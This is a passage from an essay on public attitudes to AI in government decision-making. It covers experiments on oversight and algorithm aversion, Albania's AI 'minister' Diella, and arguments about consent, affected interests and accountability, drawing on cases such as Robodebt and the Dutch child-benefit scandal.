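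The overseer mattered most for serious decisions. Having one, rather than only notifying citizens, raised the rating by 19 points for parole and 17 for police patrols, but made no significant difference for potholes. Waldman and Martin had predicted the reverse. Participants also penalised people more than algorithms for errors, at 14.8 points for each additional 10 per cent. This differs from the original finding on algorithm aversion, perhaps because reading an error rate affects people less than seeing a forecast turn out wrong.

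Oversight does not always restore legitimacy. In a related experiment, a system lost legitimacy by using a factor such as race, and neither good results nor a careful procedure could make up for the loss.

### How much weight AI should have

Several people and systems can influence a decision, so the three UK studies in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined how much weight each should have, instead of making respondents choose one. Respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and preferred it in an advisory role. They thought that AI, like experts, might improve the results but did less to give people a say or make the process fair. They also thought AI was more suitable for decisions that involve little ideology.

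That last preference matches an argument from political science. If everyone agrees on a goal, such as shorter hospital waits, an algorithm can help find the best way to reach it. But politics is largely a dispute about goals, in which people learn from one another and change their minds. A system that optimises for a fixed goal can't do that for them. This distinction is useful but hard to apply, because choices that seem technical are often political. For example, the people who program a system to shorten waits have to decide whether a long wait for one patient is worse than short waits for many.

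Public employees also prefer AI in a supporting role. *AI adoption in public administration* reports an experiment in which managers said how much AI they would be willing to introduce for managing staff, and other employees said how much they would accept. Both groups were sceptical, especially about tasks that require interpersonal skills. Managers were slightly more willing to introduce extensive AI than employees were to accept it, mainly for technical tasks. As in the layoff experiments, the two groups answered different questions, so the small gap could come from the wording.

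Support for AI in political decisions is low when pollsters ask about it in general terms. Lünich and colleagues cite a German survey in which about 15 per cent were in favour. In an October 2026 poll for the Associated Press, about eight in ten US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). But people who worry about powerful systems escaping control may not object to an algorithm that allocates parking permits.

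People don't always want more human involvement. In an experiment on permits, respondents preferred officials to have limited input into parking permits rather than substantial discretion. They also accepted AI more readily when it was accurate and cheap, when people could appeal, and when no private company was involved. Being able to appeal did not reassure the UK benefit claimants described earlier, perhaps because losing a month's income is harder to put right than losing a parking space.

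Biały and colleagues conclude from their review that people's trust in an institution can substitute for confidence in the AI it uses. Merely mentioning AI may also lower people's opinion of officials. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a study in which participants judged how likely AI or human recruiters were to discriminate against them in hiring for public-sector jobs. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, suggests that once people can imagine AI as an alternative, they may start to question whether humans are always the best option.

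### Knowing best and having the right to decide

*Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (2026) introduces the word "algority" for people's tendency to treat algorithms as authorities on what is true, and therefore on what to do, when they might otherwise defer to a human expert. The researchers surveyed 610 people in Italy between November 2022 and January 2024, starting with computer science students in Milan and then reaching others through their contacts. They asked whether AI makes fewer errors, whether it could replace experts, and whether people would rather have a human, AI or both judge a criminal case, a job interview or a loan application.

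People who trusted automation more were more willing to defer to AI, but the link was weak. The strongest correlation was 0.26, with willingness to see experts replaced, so trust accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in those answers. For criminal cases, the correlation was 0.18 and trust accounted for about 3 per cent. Other factors evidently explain most of the willingness to defer to AI, although the paper calls trust a "primary factor". People who attached more moral importance to authority were slightly less willing to let AI judge a criminal case, perhaps because they respect judges. More than 60 per cent of the sample was under 26, so the results are weak evidence about voters in general.

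Believing that AI knows best is different from believing that it has the right to decide. A doctor may know that a patient should stop smoking and still have no right to take away the cigarettes. Likewise, a citizen could think that AI would design a better budget than parliament and still want parliament to vote on it. If people think this way, they will listen to AI more as it becomes more capable, but they will not necessarily let it decide.

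### Hired by an algorithm

If people object to AI in government because it is unfamiliar, experiencing its decisions might change their minds. In a field experiment that began in February 2023, researchers offered real paid work to people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. One task paid $1 and the other $3, and the better-paid one supposedly suited people who could see the bigger picture. The researchers then told workers which task they had got and whether an algorithm or a named member of staff had chosen it. In reality, they assigned the tasks at random and everyone did the same work.

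Several days later, a seemingly unrelated survey asked whether algorithms should replace people in decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and approving visas. The 1,502 US workers who completed it gave almost the same answers whether an algorithm or a person had chosen their task, and whether or not they had got the task they wanted.

The workers had noticed who made the decision. Those assigned by the algorithm were less satisfied and put less effort into the job, and some complained that an algorithm could not know how they would perform. But their dissatisfaction did not carry over to their views on public policy. They may not have seen the connection, or they may have thought their own experience was a poor guide to what was good for society. The decision was also worth only $2, and someone with more at stake, such as a prisoner refused parole by an algorithm, might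 draw broader conclusions.

The comments workers read had more influence. Each worker rated eight expert comments. Some saw mostly positive comments about AI, others saw mostly negative ones, and the rest saw comments about fashion. Workers who read the mostly positive comments were 12 percentage points more likely than the fashion group to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. The mostly negative comments lowered support by 8 points. Sceptics also became more favourable after reading the positive comments. Views on using AI in decisions about parole and restraining orders barely changed.

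The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that people can form informed opinions about AI. It also suggests that a few paragraphs can still shift opinion on some uses of AI. Only 15 per cent of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT at the time, so opinions may have become harder to change since. If they haven't, a ministry or company that supplies most of the information about a system can create much of the support for it.

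### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decisions, says Diella was designed to handle public procurement, the government's purchase of goods and services. Rama promised that it would rid procurement of corruption. The decree appointing the cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so a human remained formally answerable for it.

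The idea has obvious appeal where people expect officials to take bribes. The German participants compared AI with politicians they found remote, while an honest Albanian company might compare it with an official who favours a rival. Job applicants who expected a biased recruiter also found AI more attractive. But the initiative came from Rama, the decision-maker, who chose AI on behalf of the companies that bid for contracts and the taxpayers who fund them.

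Diella does not appear to have taken over the decisions. In October 2026, more than a year after the announcement, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said that procurement would start using AI that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. The start may be later still, because an undated government announcement, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, sets the target for autumn of the following year.

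24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that by mid-November 2026 Diella had presented a new, centralised model of procurement in a video message. Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reports that Rama said at the presentation that technology would support every stage, but people would still make the decisions. The world's best-known AI minister therefore looks more like a spokesperson for a planned advisory system than a decision-maker.

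The agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders and cooperation with a criminal group, according to 24 ore's *OCCRP*, which relays reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. In *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, the journalist Sula (2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. Even if these allegations prove false, using an algorithm that can't take bribes doesn't rule out corruption, because people still write the requirements for each contract, choose what data the system uses and maintain it. Calling the system a minister draws attention away from these people.

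### From preference to legitimacy

Suppose that surveys in some country showed solid support for letting AI decide who gets a benefit. To conclude that its decisions were rightful, someone would need an argument like this:

1. The people affected accept AI's decisions.
2. Their acceptance shows that they consent to AI deciding.
3. Their consent makes the decisions rightful.

Polls are weaker evidence of acceptance than they appear. People often don't know how a system works or how often it fails, and the field experiment shows how easily their views on some uses can change. If learning the error rate would end their support, they have not accepted the system as it actually works.

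One remedy is a deliberative poll, in which a sample of the public receives balanced information, discusses the issue and then gives its opinion. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* describes one on the use of AI in government. The results give a better idea of what people would think if they were well informed. But people outside the sample haven't been asked, and showing that they would have agreed isn't the same as getting their agreement. Annoni made the same point about predicting the wishes of unconscious patients.

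Even informed acceptance may fall short of consent. In the eighteenth century, some philosophers held that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. David Hume objected that this was like saying a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying there, when his only alternative is to jump into the sea. A claimant who needs money for rent and has only one agency to apply to is in much the same position, and may put up with its algorithm only because they have no better option.

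A government could let people choose to have a human decide, but the choice would mean little if the algorithm took a day and the official took three months. Most of the legal rights described earlier let people ask for a human only after the algorithm has decided. The Hamburg students' votes, which came before the decision, are better evidence of consent than a rating on a slider. But one partner's vote could still impose a decision-maker on the other.

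Governments face this problem on a much larger scale, because they cannot get everyone's consent. If 60 per cent of citizens agree to let AI decide, the other 40 per cent have still not consented. Defenders of majority rule usually argue instead that everyone has an equal vote and that those who lose one vote may win the next. This argument is less convincing when the same people always bear the consequences. Non-claimants, who greatly outnumber claimants, were a little more willing than claimants to let AI decide about benefits.

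A numerical example shows how badly a vote can reflect what is at stake. Imagine that an AI system picks a site for wind turbines in a town of 1,000 people. The turbines save 950 of them €20 a year each and cost the 50 who live beside the site €500 each. The total effect is

(950 × €20) − (50 × €500) = €19,000 − €25,000 = −€6,000.

The town would approve the site by 950 votes to 50, although the town as a whole would lose more than it gained. Giving people votes in proportion to their stake would reverse the result. But somebody would have to measure the stakes, and everyone would have a reason to exaggerate their own.

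Consent is also not enough to make a decision rightful. Citizens who agree to let AI decide have not agreed to every mistake it will make, just as patients who consent to an operation do not excuse the surgeon from negligence. Somebody has to explain the decision, correct it and pay compensation if necessary, and AI can't pay damages or lose an election. The employees' objection that AI could not take responsibility for a layoff would therefore hold even if all their colleagues had voted for the system.

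Public consent to the use of AI may also expire. A democratic government stays legitimate partly because voters can remove it. But if an agency dismisses the staff who used to decide cases and loses their expertise, later voters may find that even a new minister can't replace the AI system.

### Giving everyone affected a say

Many democratic theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this principle would give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything, which is much more than its supporters usually intend. Who is affected depends on what the voters decide, so nobody can identify the people affected before choosing the voters. The only safe solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect.

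When governments use AI, their decisions can affect many people besides the person whose case is being decided. An algorithm that recommends parole affects prisoners, their families, the victims of any future crimes and the taxpayers who fund the prisons. Most experiments count only the person whose case is being decided as affected. A prisoner has more at stake than a taxpayer, but that does not entitle the prisoner to choose whichever decision-maker is more likely to grant parole.

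The principle is more practical if people have a say but not a veto. Prisoners and victims could both help decide which factors a parole algorithm may consider and which errors it should avoid, without either group controlling individual cases. The principle doesn't rule out AI, since the people consulted might want it, but it does count against introducing AI without asking them, as most governments have done. It also makes better use of preferences than the argument from consent does, because a government considers them before it decides instead of using them afterwards to justify its decision.

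### Good results and accountable officials

One reply is that results matter more than participation. Researchers have estimated that using an algorithm to decide where refugees settle could raise their employment by 40 to 70 per cent compared with officials' assignments. Refugees generally have no vote in the country that takes them in. Many would surely rather have a job than a seat on a consultation panel, and it would be odd to call the method that gets fewer of them into work more legitimate.

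This argument is persuasive as long as people agree on what a good result is. A refugee might prefer living near relatives to a better chance of a job, and an algorithm that improves job prospects would then serve somebody else's goal. The easiest way to learn what people prefer is to ask them, so even an argument from results needs some input from the people affected. Such an argument works best for narrow, measurable tasks whose purpose is undisputed.

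Another reply is that citizens already accept the authority of tax inspectors and planning officers without consenting to each decision, because the law grants that authority and elected politicians supervise the officials. If a minister lawfully delegates a task to AI, answers for the outcome and can take the task back, the decision might be legitimate even if most people would have preferred a human. On this view, public opposition in a poll is a political problem for the minister but doesn't prove that the decision was wrongful.

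This reply seems the stronger of the two, because it leaves room for disagreement about goals and makes clear who is to blame. But it depends on officials who can notice errors and are willing to correct them. Officials who approve an algorithm's decisions without understanding them can hardly prevent mistakes, even if they can be punished for them. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for four years despite having many accountable officials.

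The Dutch government relied on an algorithm to detect fraud in child benefits, wrongly accused thousands of families, and resigned over the affair in 2021. The resignation held ministers accountable, but only after the harm was done. The families were the first to know that the accusations were false. This is a reason to give the people affected a say, whether or not a decision needs their consent to be legitimate.
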